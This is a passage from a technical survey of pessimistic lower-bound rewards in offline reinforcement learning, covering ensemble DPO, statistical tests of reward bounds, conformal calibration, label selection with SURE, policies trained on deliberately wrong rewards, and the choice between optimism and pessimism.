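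Barla and colleagues prove that the resulting lead is a lower bound for all prompts and answers at once, and that the data needs to cover only the best policy. The theorem applies to finite tables of prompts and answers. With 100 prompts, 10 possible answers to each and 95 percent confidence, it requires an ensemble of 43 members. The ensembles in the experiments were too small for the theorem to cover, though two or three members were enough to stabilize training. The theory also doesn't define a baseline for a new prompt, which has no recorded answers to average.

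The experiments used comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset with answers from many language models. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. The version of DPO with the lowest loss on held-out data was not the best one. PEPO's win rate rose and then stayed level. The table compares PEPO with two earlier pessimistic variants, each at its best epoch.

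| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

This is the strongest of these results for pessimism, because the differences are several times the standard errors and plain DPO clearly collapses. It doesn't separate the effect of taking the minimum from the effect of using several models, though. The natural comparison, as for PDS, is an ensemble that averages its members, but the main results don't include one. The advantage over the earlier variants also shrinks when the answers come from the starting model itself, which is the case their guarantees cover.

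Splitting the data gives each member less to train on, and on two of the models, adding members beyond the best number lowered the win rate. Splitting also doesn't remove every shared error. All members start from the same language model, and if the people who made the comparisons were swayed by length, every subset reflects that.

Generating answers also takes longer. The exact method draws an answer from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on how far the others agree. If the lowest adjusted probabilities add up to only 0.01 over all answers, it can take about 300 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of accepting an answer. For their larger experiments, Barla and colleagues therefore used an approximation that combines the members token by token. It was faster than the exact method but had a lower win rate, and plain DPO was faster still. PEPO also produces several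 models that must run together, so it suits the last stage of training better than an intermediate one.

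## Checking the bound against true rewards and buying labels to tighten it

Every penalty described so far depends on assumptions that may be false, such as that the reward is linear in known features or that ensemble members make independent errors. If some true rewards are available, the simplest test is to set aside a random sample of labels before fitting the reward model, then compare each held-out label with r_low. Unlike the compatibility check for rewards inferred from demonstrations, this test can show that a bound is too high.

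### Violations on the data and under the policy

The violation rate is the share of held-out labels that fall below the bound, and it does not measure how large the violations are. At γ = 0.99, a bound that is 0.001 too high at every state-action pair has a violation rate of 100 percent but overstates a policy's return by only 0.1. A bound that is 5 too high for 1 percent of the policy's time and exact elsewhere has a violation rate of 1 percent but overstates the return by 5. The average violation, counted as zero wherever the bound holds, distinguishes these two cases. The average gap between the labels and the bound measures overall looseness, although violations at some pairs can cancel looseness at others.

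These figures all depend on where the labels come from. Suppose r_low is 0.2 too low at common pairs, which are 98 percent of the data, and 0.5 too high at rare pairs, which are the other 2 percent. Because r_low overestimates the reward at rare pairs, the learned policy spends 60 percent of its time there.

| Measure | On the data | Under the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 2% | 60% |
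| Average violation | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Average gap | 0.19 | −0.22 |

The bound passes a 95 percent test on the data but overstates the learned policy's return by 22. Weighting each held-out label by the policy's occupancy of that state-action pair, divided by the pair's share of the data, would correct for this. Labels from rare pairs would get a weight of 30, and the others about 0.4. But only about six of 300 random labels would come from rare pairs, so the corrected figures would be very noisy. The occupancies are also hard to estimate from fixed data.

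### Zero violations and noisy rewards

Finding no violations of the bound is weaker evidence than it seems. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends to surgeons the "rule of three" that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients has a complication, the 95 percent upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. Similarly, zero violations in 300 independent checks are compatible with a violation rate of 1 percent, since the chance of seeing none at that rate is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05.

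The brain stimulator's 160 scores could bring the limit down to 1.9 percent at best, if all were held out and independent. The repaired regret bound for SPL needed a failure rate of at most 0.00004, which would take about 75,000 checks without a violation to confirm. No realistic number of checks can establish uniform validity over a large set of pairs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm. For a reward bound, this means asking whether the checks included the pairs where violations were likely.

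Noise creates the opposite problem, because a recorded reward is a single outcome and r(s,a) is an average. In the earlier delivery example, the corridor had a true success rate of 0.88 and a lower bound of 0.87. The bound is valid and tight, but 12 percent of trips fail and earn 0, so 12 percent of the labels fall below it. With normally distributed noise, nearly half of the labels fall below a bound that is slightly under the average. Lowering the bound until these apparent violations disappeared would make it far too loose.

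The average gap avoids this problem because noise in the labels cancels out, but measuring a small gap still takes many labels. With 300 corridor trips, the average reward has a standard error of 0.019, so the test can't distinguish a gap of 0.01 from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take more than 4,000 trips.

Checking the average reward at individual pairs requires repeated labels at the same pair. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, use such repeats to measure a model's error. Suppose a model predicts r̂ at a pair with two independent labels, y₁ and y₂. The product (y₁ − r̂)(y₂ − r̂) averages to the square of the model's error because the noise in the two labels is unrelated. Spreading n labels evenly over M pairs gives about n²/(2M) such repeats, or about one for 160 labels and 10,000 pairs. Lee and Barber prove that a confidence interval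 for the average reward that is valid without further assumptions can become arbitrarily narrow only if M is much smaller than n².

When states are continuous, the same state-action pair almost never appears twice. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that an assumption-free interval for the average reward at a pair must then be at least as wide as one for a single noisy outcome. For example, if every pair gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, the true average is 0.5 everywhere, but an assumption-free 95 percent lower bound could be above zero at no more than 10 percent of pairs, even with more labels. Methods such as PDS get tighter bounds only because they assume the reward has a particular form.

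### Environments that the labels cannot distinguish

A bound can't be tested where there are no labels, even if the labels elsewhere are noiseless. The stimulator's record, for example, may contain no scores from the seconds after a change of amplitude, when the signals are unsettled. Two patients could then have the same rewards whenever the signals have settled but different rewards when they are unsettled, −2 for the first patient and −5, the lowest possible value, for the second. If the signals behave identically in both patients, the two records have the same distribution, so no test of the records can tell the patients apart.

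A bound of −2.2 for the unsettled seconds is valid for the first patient but much too high for the second. Only the minimum of −5 is valid for both. Any higher bound requires an assumption that connects the unsettled seconds to the settled ones, for example that the reward changes smoothly with the signals.

*Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (2025) applies the known minimum to values in this way. If a state-action pair appears at most once in the data at a given step, the method sets the penalty to the full range of the remaining rewards.

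### Simulators with hidden rewards

Simulators allow the most complete tests. Researchers can hide the rewards from the learner, then compute the true reward at any state-action pair and run the learned policy to see which pairs it visits. This gives exact violation rates both on the data and under the policy, although the results may not carry over to a real patient or robot.

Few papers seem to report how often the true reward falls below the bound, and papers on lower-bound rewards usually report returns instead. The closest published results are Liu, Lu and Sun's coverage figures for simulated rewards and Kidambi and colleagues' comparison of pessimistic and true returns, though that comparison concerned errors about transitions.

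In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for language models to produce 90 percent intervals, then measured the prediction error on the half of the test examples with the lowest estimated uncertainty. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the mean squared error was 0.013, compared with 0.042 for the best alternative, so the intervals are good at identifying reliable predictions. But making every interval half as wide would leave the error and the ranking of examples by uncertainty unchanged, so the test doesn't show whether 90 percent of rewards fall inside the intervals.

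### Conformal bounds

Pan and colleagues calibrated their intervals with conformal prediction, which uses held-out labels to set the margin. With 99 held-out labels, for example, the method calculates how much the reward model overestimated each one and uses the 95th smallest overestimate as the margin. If that is 0.4, the method subtracts 0.4 from every new prediction. If the new label and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new overestimate is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the margin when its rank is 96 or higher, which happens 5 percent of the time.

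This works however bad the reward model is. For independent samples from one distribution, *C-GRPO* (2026) puts the coverage between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of held-out labels. But the bound applies to a single noisy reward, so it can be much lower than a bound on the average reward needs to be.

The 5 percent is also an average over all pairs, so a bound could fail for every patient in a group that makes up 5 percent of the population and hold for everyone else. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) points out this risk to subgroups of patients and explains that guaranteeing coverage at every point without assumptions would require intervals of infinite expected length when features are continuous.

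A more serious difficulty for reinforcement learning is that a new policy visits different states and takes different actions, so its rewards are not exchangeable with the recorded ones. For a fixed policy that makes single decisions, *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022) restores coverage by weighting the data by the ratio between the new policy's distribution and the old one's. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that when the policy changes repeatedly during training, such ratios alone don't account for how later data depends on earlier updates. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) instead adds an offset to the old margin, but this requires a known limit on how much a policy change can affect the errors.

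*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that using a calibrated bound to choose the policy also invalidates the coverage guarantee, because the policy then depends on the calibration data. Picking the most ambitious policy that still looks safe favors policies whose risk the data happens to understate, just as picking the highest lower bound favors bounds that exceed the true reward.

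Their solution starts from data collected by a safe policy and limits how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the safe one. It loosens this limit step by step and stops before the estimated risk, corrected for limited data, exceeds the user's tolerance. If violations of the reward bound were treated as the harm, the same procedure could in principle limit the violation rate under the new policy, but it would need a record of violations under a policy already known to be safe.

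Conformal methods can also handle human comparisons, where nobody observes the reward. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first constructs a set of likely choices that contains a person's actual choice with probability at least 1 − γ, where γ is now an error rate. It then keeps every reward difference under which the choice would fall in this set with probability at least 1 − γ/α. This excludes the true difference with probability at most α.

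With γ = 0.02 and α = 0.1, the required probability is 0.8. If the set for a pair of answers contains only "A wins", the Bradley-Terry model implies that A's reward exceeds B's by at least log 4, or about 1.39. If the set contains both outcomes, any difference in reward remains possible.

The result depends on both the preference model and exchangeability. If real choice probabilities differ from the model's by 0.02 on average, the guaranteed limit on failures rises from 10 to 20 percent. Liu and colleagues also prove that pessimism based on these sets can bias the learned policy, and that adding unlabeled prompts doesn't necessarily remove the bias.

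### Intervals for a policy's return

Another option is to test the return directly and ignore the rewards at individual pairs. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration*, consider every Q-function that is consistent with the recorded transitions and changes by at most η per unit of distance between state-action pairs. The lowest and highest returns among these functions form an interval, whose width is at most

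2ηε / (1 − γ)

where ε is the largest distance from any possible pair to its nearest recorded one. With η = 1, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the width is at most 10. If J_low for the learned policy is above the upper end of the interval, something is wrong with the reward bound or with the assumptions behind the interval.

The recorded transitions don't have to be independent, which suits data from a single long session. However, the method assumes that rewards and transitions are deterministic, and the data can't confirm η for pairs far from the recorded ones. In five dimensions, halving ε takes about 32 times as much data. *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) constructs intervals from a chosen class of candidate Q-functions and gives separate guarantees for their coverage and width. Either kind of return interval is useful for deciding whether to deploy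 a policy, but it doesn't show which rewards are wrong.

### Which labels reduce regret

When a bound is valid but loose, more labels can tighten it. Chaudhari and colleagues studied which states to label under UDS. Zhang and colleagues derived the central inequality to choose labels for a PDS-style lower bound. Their method is called Successor-Guided Uncertainty Reduction (SURE).

After b labels, their regret bound is

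regret ≤ Γ_off + [ 2α_b / (1 − γ) ] · √( E[ σ_b(s,a)² ] )

with the average taken over the best policy's occupancy. Here α_b·σ_b(s,a) is the PDS penalty after b labels, with σ_b(s,a) = √(φᵀΛ_b⁻¹φ). The first term, Γ_off, covers errors about where actions lead, so labels can reduce only the second.

The derivation of Γ_off has a gap. Zhang and colleagues use the largest uncertainty among recorded pairs, arguing that pessimism keeps the learned policy near the data. But the quantity they need to bound involves the best policy for r_low, which may visit pairs that aren't in the data. Comparing the learned policy directly with the best policy for the true reward fixes this. The term then becomes the average transition uncertainty along the path of the best policy for the true reward, and it still doesn't depend on the labels.

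Labeling one more pair reduces the average of σ² by exactly

φᵀΛ_b⁻¹ΣΛ_b⁻¹φ / ( 1 + σ_b(s,a)² )

where Σ is the average of φφᵀ under the best policy's occupancy. The formula doesn't contain the new reward, so the learner can calculate the gain before paying for the label. In a lookup table with a ridge parameter of 1, a pair with n labels that takes up a share p of the policy's time has a gain of p/[(n + 1)(n + 2)].

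### Combining reachability and uncertainty

The best policy's occupancy is unknown, so SURE uses a measure of reachability instead. It first trains a policy on the current lower-bound rewards and takes the highest-valued recorded transitions as targets. For each unlabeled transition, it estimates how much the policy's path after that transition overlaps with the targets.

It does this with successor features, which are the discounted sum of the features the policy will encounter. In a lookup table, the overlap with a target is the expected discounted number of visits to it. A transition that leads to the target exactly once, ten steps later, has an overlap of 0.90 at γ = 0.99. SURE turns the average overlaps into a distribution ρ. It gives 10 percent of the weight to the behavior policy's distribution, in case the current value estimates are misleading. The score is

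ρ(s,a) · σ_b(s,a)² / ( 1 + σ_b(s,a)² )

In the navigation and locomotion experiments, SURE starts by labeling 64 random transitions. In each later round, it labels the 64 highest-scoring transitions, refits the bound and retrains the policy.

The score takes less computation than the exact gain, but it can rank transitions differently. The table assumes a lookup table with the same number of recorded transitions at each pair, and uses the same reachability weights for both rules.

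| Pair | Labels so far | Weight | Exact gain | SURE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 0.48 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| B | 3 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| C | 0 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| D | 0 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The exact rule picks C, while SURE picks B, because SURE's score falls roughly as 1/n as labels accumulate and the exact gain falls as 1/n². SURE therefore gives less weight to uncertainty than the regret bound suggests.

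Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for the exact rule with fixed weights, the label-dependent part of the regret bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels, ignoring logarithms. Halving it therefore takes four times as many labels. The theorem doesn't apply to SURE's approximate score or changing weights, and it requires the recorded transitions to cover every feature direction that the best policy uses.

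### How many labels SURE needed

The approximation did not hurt performance in small simulated problems where the linear assumptions hold exactly. In one problem with 48 states, four actions and 4,096 recorded transitions, SURE and the exact rule both needed 12 labels to reach 95 percent of the return obtained with every transition labeled, while random selection needed 132.

Zhang and colleagues then tested four larger tasks in which the program had to learn its features from data. The table shows the percentage of distinct states each method had to label to reach the same 95 percent level, based on 50 runs. IDRL is an earlier method that chooses labels to distinguish between promising policies.

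| Task | SURE | Reachability only | Uncertainty only | IDRL | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20 | 1.46 | 1.96 | 0.32 | 2.25 |
| Large maze | 0.15 | 2.51 | 2.79 | 0.64 | 2.88 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.71 | 4.10 | 2.49 | 6.18 | 7.06 |

In the fourth task, with two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, SURE needed labels for 3.17 percent of the transitions. The percentages understate the labeling effort because the datasets differ greatly in size. The 0.15 percent for the large maze is about 6,000 labels out of four million transitions, while the 3.17 percent for the two rooms is only about 475 out of 15,000.

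Combining the two signals clearly helped in reaching 95 percent of the full-feedback return. On the half-cheetah, it made little difference at 80 percent, where SURE needed labels for 0.30 percent of states and random selection needed them for 0.36 percent. In the large maze, SURE used about 20 times as much computing as random selection but reached 90 percent with about a thirtieth of the labels. With two other base learners, it needed 4.4 to 13.7 times fewer labels than random selection to reach 90 percent.

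All these results measure return, and a policy can have a high return even if its reward bound is invalid. The theorem behind the bound also assumes that rewards are linear in the features, which isn't guaranteed for the learned features in these four tasks. Zhang and colleagues created the labeling problem by removing the true rewards from the standard maze and half-cheetah datasets, so someone could restore them and count exactly how often the lower bound exceeds the true reward.

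With real data, the labels SURE buys would make a poor test of the bound, because SURE chooses them by reachability and uncertainty and then fits the reward model to them. A fair test needs a separate random sample. A sample of 300 labels would use up nearly two thirds of the 475 that SURE needed in the two rooms.

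## How pessimistic rewards change the policies trained on them

Researchers usually judge a lower-bound reward by the return of the policies it produces. But a policy can have a high return even if its training rewards contained no information about the task. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) shows this by training standard offline algorithms on three kinds of wrong reward: zero for every transition, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

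### Good policies from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms. Two of them, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. Xie and colleagues proposed PSPI as a practical method for pessimism about whole policies. The other three were IQL, Conservative Q-Learning and the Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from recent steps and a target return.

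The table shows ATAC's scores on six of the 15 D4RL datasets, averaged over ten runs. Imitation means copying the recorded actions without using rewards. Medium replay data comes from many policies of different quality.

| Robot | Data | Recorded policy | Imitation | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
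| Hopper | Medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper | Medium replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker | Medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah | Medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah | Medium and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium hopper data, all three wrong rewards gave better policies than the true reward. The recorded hopper fell after 457 steps on average, while these policies stayed upright for nearly the full 1,000. The hopper's true reward includes a point for every step without a fall, so staying upright alone earns a lot. A hopper that stands still for 1,000 steps scores about 31 on the D4RL scale, and the policy trained on random data and negated rewards probably learned to do this.

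Policies trained on wrong rewards did much worse on the medium replay data, which contains many different ways to stay upright. They also did no better than imitation on the half-cheetah, whose episodes always last 1,000 steps. When trained on both medium and expert data, they scored about as well as the medium recordings alone, so they made little use of the expert recordings.

Li, Misra and colleagues gave the learner some help in the experiments. For every dataset and type of reward, they tried up to four settings of each algorithm's pessimism and kept the one with the best true score. They also deleted the transitions in which the hopper or walker fell, so that falling would count as leaving the data, which required knowing which transitions were failures.

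Deleting the falls also makes Conservative Q-Learning's results hard to interpret. On the medium walker data, it scored 81.4 with true rewards and between 1.2 and 14.5 with wrong ones. But with true rewards and the falls deleted, it scored only 2.1, so the wrong rewards were probably not the main cause of the drop. ATAC scored 86.4 in the same test, almost the same as with the falls included.

The paper also covers 15 Meta-World tasks for a robot arm, each with 10 recordings of a scripted policy and 100 of a noisy version of it. On inserting a peg, ATAC succeeded 82 percent of the time with true rewards and 83 to 92 percent with wrong ones, compared with 58 percent for imitation. On opening a drawer, it succeeded 72 percent of the time with true rewards and 35 to 69 percent with wrong ones, compared with 88 percent for imitation. In these datasets, an episode ended with a special flag when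 the robot succeeded, which is a kind of success label, and otherwise ran until a time limit. Li, Misra and colleagues note that the original tasks, which have no such flag, would generally not favor good policies in this way.

### Pessimism as a constraint

A pessimistic learner gives low values to state-action pairs that are missing from the data. If these values are low enough, the learned policy avoids such pairs whatever the recorded rewards are. Write r̃ for the training reward, and let c(s,a) be 1 at pairs missing from the data and 0 elsewhere. The learner then approximately solves a constrained problem:

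maximize J(π) under r̃, subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ) ] = 0

Li, Misra and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data the survival instinct. It applies to the policy's whole future path, not only its next action, because copying a recorded action keeps the policy within the data for one step but may lead to a state from which the data records no further actions.

The proof uses the set of all reward functions that equal r̃ on the data and may be as low as −R elsewhere. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm has low regret under all of these functions at once. One of them is r̃ − λc, which subtracts λ for every step outside the data, so the learned policy can spend only a little time there. Li, Misra and colleagues prove this low-regret property for ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, including versions of MOPO and MOReL, but not for IQL or Conservative Q-Learning.

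Staying within the data is useful only if the data favors good behavior, a property the paper calls positive data bias. The data has a positive bias of 1/ε for a given class of training rewards if, for every reward in the class, every policy that solves the constrained problem has a true regret of at most ε. If a policy solves the problem only to within a tolerance δ, its regret may exceed ε by an amount proportional to δ.

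The main theorem assumes that the data covers the best policy. With high probability, it then guarantees

regret ≤ ε + O(ι), with ι = δ + κ(δ) + an error that vanishes as the data grows

Here δ is the discounted time that a policy may spend outside the data, and κ(δ) is the most extra training reward it could gain by doing so. ι also bounds a discounted average of the probability that the policy has left the data.

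The theorem requires R to be at least K/δ + 2, where K is an upper limit on κ. In the worst case, K is 2/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the learner then has to allow for rewards as low as −2,002 outside the data, although training rewards lie between −1 and 1. This is much more pessimistic than a valid bound on the reward needs to be.

Data produced entirely by an optimal expert has infinite positive bias, because a policy can stay within the data only by acting as the expert did. An expert who occasionally takes very bad actions can remove the bias, since a policy could then take those actions all the time without leaving the data. Positive bias also arises when people stop a recording as soon as something goes wrong, because longer recordings then tend to be better.

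Li, Misra and colleagues estimate the bias by dividing the best achievable return by the gap between it and the worst return from the three wrong rewards. If the best score is 100, the estimate for ATAC is about 12 (100/8.5) on the medium hopper data and about 1.7 (100/59) on the half-cheetah with medium and expert data.

The constraint can also serve as a safety measure. On 16 simulated driving and navigation datasets, Li, Misra and colleagues deleted every transition with a safety cost and ran ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine datasets, compared with seven for the best specialized algorithm on each. But on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, its cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit. These results are averages over only three runs.

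### A grid world with lava

A small example shows how a policy can succeed with misleading rewards. A robot moves on a five-by-five grid for up to 20 steps. It earns 1 for reaching a key, loses 1 for touching lava and loses 0.01 for most other actions. In 100 of the 500 recorded episodes, the robot takes the best route to the key. In the other 400, it always takes the same route into the lava. Each recording stops when the robot touches the lava but continues after it reaches the key.

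Imitation follows the more common route and gets a return of −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration gets 0.92, the best possible return, whether it uses the true rewards or any of the three wrong ones.

Since there are no records after the lava, the algorithm values the rest of that episode at least 1 below the lowest return that the training rewards allow. With zero rewards, and ignoring the smaller penalties for rare actions, the lava route is worth −1 and the key route 0. With negated rewards, touching the lava earns 1, but the penalty for the missing records after it is at least 2. The delivery robot had the opposite problem, because ending the episode early looked attractive.

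If the recordings had continued after the lava, zero rewards would give the learner no reason to avoid it. The penalties for rare actions would even favor the lava route, which appears four times as often as the route to the key. The policy succeeds because the people who collected the data recognized failure and stopped recording.

### Checking whether the reward mattered

A lower-bound reward may therefore contribute little to the high score of a policy trained on it. On medium hopper data, for example, PDS scored 73.9 with IQL as the base learner. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, IQL scored 53.1 to 63.0 on the standard medium hopper dataset with wrong rewards. The two setups differ in the amount of data and the treatment of falls, but most of the score apparently requires no reward information. The 11-point gap between PDS and the best wrong reward is a rough measure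 of what PDS's rewards contributed, but a better one than the full score.

Li, Misra and colleagues recommend running offline algorithms with wrong rewards as well as true ones. The main comparisons for UDS, PDS and SPL don't include this control, which would replace every reward, including the labeled ones, with a wrong value. They compare each method with other ways of filling in rewards, with training on the labeled data alone and, for UDS and PDS, with true rewards.

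Some of the reported differences still show that the reward mattered. On the hopper with random labeled data and expert unlabeled data, PDS far outscored UDS using the same transitions and base learner, so positive data bias alone can't explain the difference. In the brain stimulation simulation, SPL also did better than plain prediction with the same data and learner.

*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) includes a closely related control for its method, PAINT, which learns from rewards based on patients' labels. The researchers negated some or all of these rewards, and performance deteriorated significantly only when all of them were wrong. The paper suggests that pessimism kept the policy close to the demonstrations, which already aimed for healthy glucose levels. PAINT therefore seems to tolerate labeling mistakes, but this also means that good performance is weak evidence that the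 labels are accurate.

Another useful control for a lower-bound reward would be to shuffle its values among the transitions, which keeps their range and average but removes their connection to states and actions. Each control should use the same base learner, treatment of episode endings and amount of tuning as the real method. If researchers choose settings by true return, even a policy trained on random rewards benefits from some information about the task.

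### When pessimism is too strong

A large enough penalty makes the lower bound so loose that every reward PDS estimates is zero. Any preference between recorded actions then comes from the base learner and the data. In the experiment with zero rewards, ATAC still learned a good policy on the medium hopper data. On the half-cheetah with medium and expert data, it scored about half of what it reached with true rewards, and lower than the recorded policy.

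Before that point, pessimism mainly harms good actions with few labels. Suppose a standard action is known to have a reward of 0.5, while a newer one has a true reward of 0.6 and labels with a standard deviation of 0.5. The newer action needs about 68 labels before its lower bound exceeds 0.5 on average with the usual 95 percent margin. It needs about 271 with the corrected margin for 100 actions and about 710 with the margin for a million pairs. In offline learning, no further labels arrive, so the learner may never choose the newer action.

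Pessimism can also preserve undesirable behavior from the data. Li, Misra and colleagues warn that if the data reflects social biases, relabeling it with a better reward may not correct the policy. More varied data gives the reward more influence but also makes the policy more sensitive to errors in the reward.

### When imitation does better

If the recorded behavior is already nearly optimal, copying it can be better than choosing by lower bounds. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad et al., 2021) examines how the two approaches relate.

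A choice between two actions shows when each approach works. Suppose the better action has a reward of 0.6 and the other 0.5, and each label has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows how often each rule picks the better action, with a 95 percent margin for the lower bounds.

| Better action's share of records | Total records | Most common action | Highest average | Highest lower bound |
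|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 100% | 73% | 95% |
| 10% | 100 | 0% | 73% | 33% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0% | 97% | 80% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, imitation is best because an action's frequency is a better guide than its noisy rewards. The lower bound does better than the plain average because its margin penalizes the rare action, which happens to be the worse one. In the second row, the same margin favors the wrong action, so the lower bound does worse than the plain average. With enough data the lower bound selects the right action, but imitation fails however much data there is.

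With enough data, imitation works in this one-state problem if the better action makes up more than half of the records, which means the best policy's coverage ratio is below 2. A learner can't tell whether this is true from the actions alone, because the first two rows would look the same without rewards. Imitation is therefore sensible only if there is an independent reason to trust the people or program that produced the data.

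### Optimistic labels for exploration

When the learner can try actions itself, optimistic rewards often work better than pessimistic ones. In *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assign unlabeled recordings an approximate upper bound on their reward. The learner uses the recordings to reach many places and find out which ones earn a reward.

Suppose recordings show routes to four rooms, one of which contains a reward of 1. If every unlabeled transition is given a reward of 0, the learner has no reason to visit any room. If each room is initially labeled 1 instead, the learner visits them in turn, lowering the label of each empty room, until it finds the reward. This takes at most four visits if one visit is enough to determine a room's reward.

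The mathematics of regret explains the change of sign. Let r_up be an upper bound on the true reward, and J_up(π) the return of a policy π under it. If π̂ is within ε_base of the best policy for r_up, then

J(π*) ≤ J_up(π*) ≤ J_up(π̂) + ε_base

and subtracting J(π̂) gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E[ r_up(s,a) − r(s,a) ] / (1 − γ) + ε_base

where the average is over the occupancy of the learned policy π̂. For a lower bound, the corresponding average is over the best policy's occupancy. A learner that can interact collects rewards exactly where π̂ goes, so an upper bound tightens where it needs to. A lower bound that is too loose along the best policy's path may stay loose, because the learner has no reason to go there. Offline, the learner can't correct overestimates along its own path, so a lower bound is the safer choice.

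Li, Zhang and colleagues train a reward model on the learner's own experience and add a bonus for novelty. They compute the bonus with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to match its output at the state-action pairs the learner has visited. The difference between their outputs is usually large at unfamiliar pairs and shrinks with experience. This difference is a rough measure of uncertainty, so the resulting reward labels aren't upper bounds with a known probability.

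They tested the method on six AntMaze tasks, three simulated-hand tasks and three tasks for a robot arm with a camera. Across these tasks, only this method largely matched the performance of the same learner given true rewards for the recordings. The other methods included minimum-reward labels, as in UDS, and plain reward predictions. Plain predictions did poorly in the mazes, presumably because a model whose training data contains no reward yet predicts none anywhere, but they were competitive on the hand tasks. With camera images, performance with optimistic labels fell further short of performance with true rewards.

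With optimistic labels, the learner also visited more of all six mazes than it did with plain predictions. A novelty bonus on the learner's own experience, without the recordings, also led to wide exploration but took much longer. The bonus draws the learner back to places near the edge of what it has visited, whereas optimistic labels on recordings can draw it to distant places and show it how to get there.

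The recordings still have to include the right places. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed all transitions near the goal of a large maze, the method never succeeded until they added a novelty bonus to the learner's own experience as well. With 1 percent of the recordings, the method largely matched the learner with true rewards. When they removed every transition that moved toward the goal, the method did well and the learner with true rewards failed. The method could find the missing actions by exploring, which is not possible in offline learning.

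Optimistic reward labels are suitable only when trying a bad action is acceptable. In a brain stimulator, they would lead the policy to favor the settings whose effects on the patient are least certain.

### Adjusting pessimism before and after deployment

Several recent methods vary the degree of pessimism instead of fixing it in advance. *UNIQ* (2026) sets it separately for each state. It estimates state values with an expectile, a weighted average that equals the ordinary average at a level of 0.5 and approaches the highest value as the level rises toward 1. The level is

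τ(s) = τ_min + (τ_max − τ_min) · σ( −β_τ [ u(s) − 1 ] )

where u(s) is a normalized measure of uncertainty, σ is the logistic function and β_τ controls how sharply the level changes. With levels between 0.5 and 0.9 and β_τ = 2, a state with an uncertainty of 0.5 gets a level of 0.79, and one with an uncertainty of 2 gets 0.55. UNIQ uses conformal calibration to set the threshold and updates it during training. It also subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement from every value, and the multiplier is different for each task, so calibration doesn't remove the need for tuning.

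The right degree of pessimism may also depend on whether the task changes after offline training. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies policies that continue to learn in the real environment. The most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, but the most optimistic one did best when the rewards and transitions changed. This reversal appeared in four further controlled settings.

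The paper's method, HiP3, therefore trains a collection of policies offline. It treats the predicted reward and a score for certainty as separate objectives, and keeps policies with different tradeoffs between them. During online learning, another algorithm chooses a policy for the current state, based on the rewards observed so far. HiP3 had the best average performance on both unchanged and new tasks. But choosing a policy requires online rewards, so HiP3 can't be used to decide how pessimistic a purely offline learner should be.

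Online interaction alone may not correct a pessimistic learner's low value estimates. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a value function carried over from offline training remained too low, while a newly initialized one improved quickly and had smaller errors. The algorithms it studied had no explicit penalty, and the paper attributes the low values to poor recorded trajectories, whose low returns spread backward through the Q-function. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds a second value function and prepares it for the new data before online learning begins.

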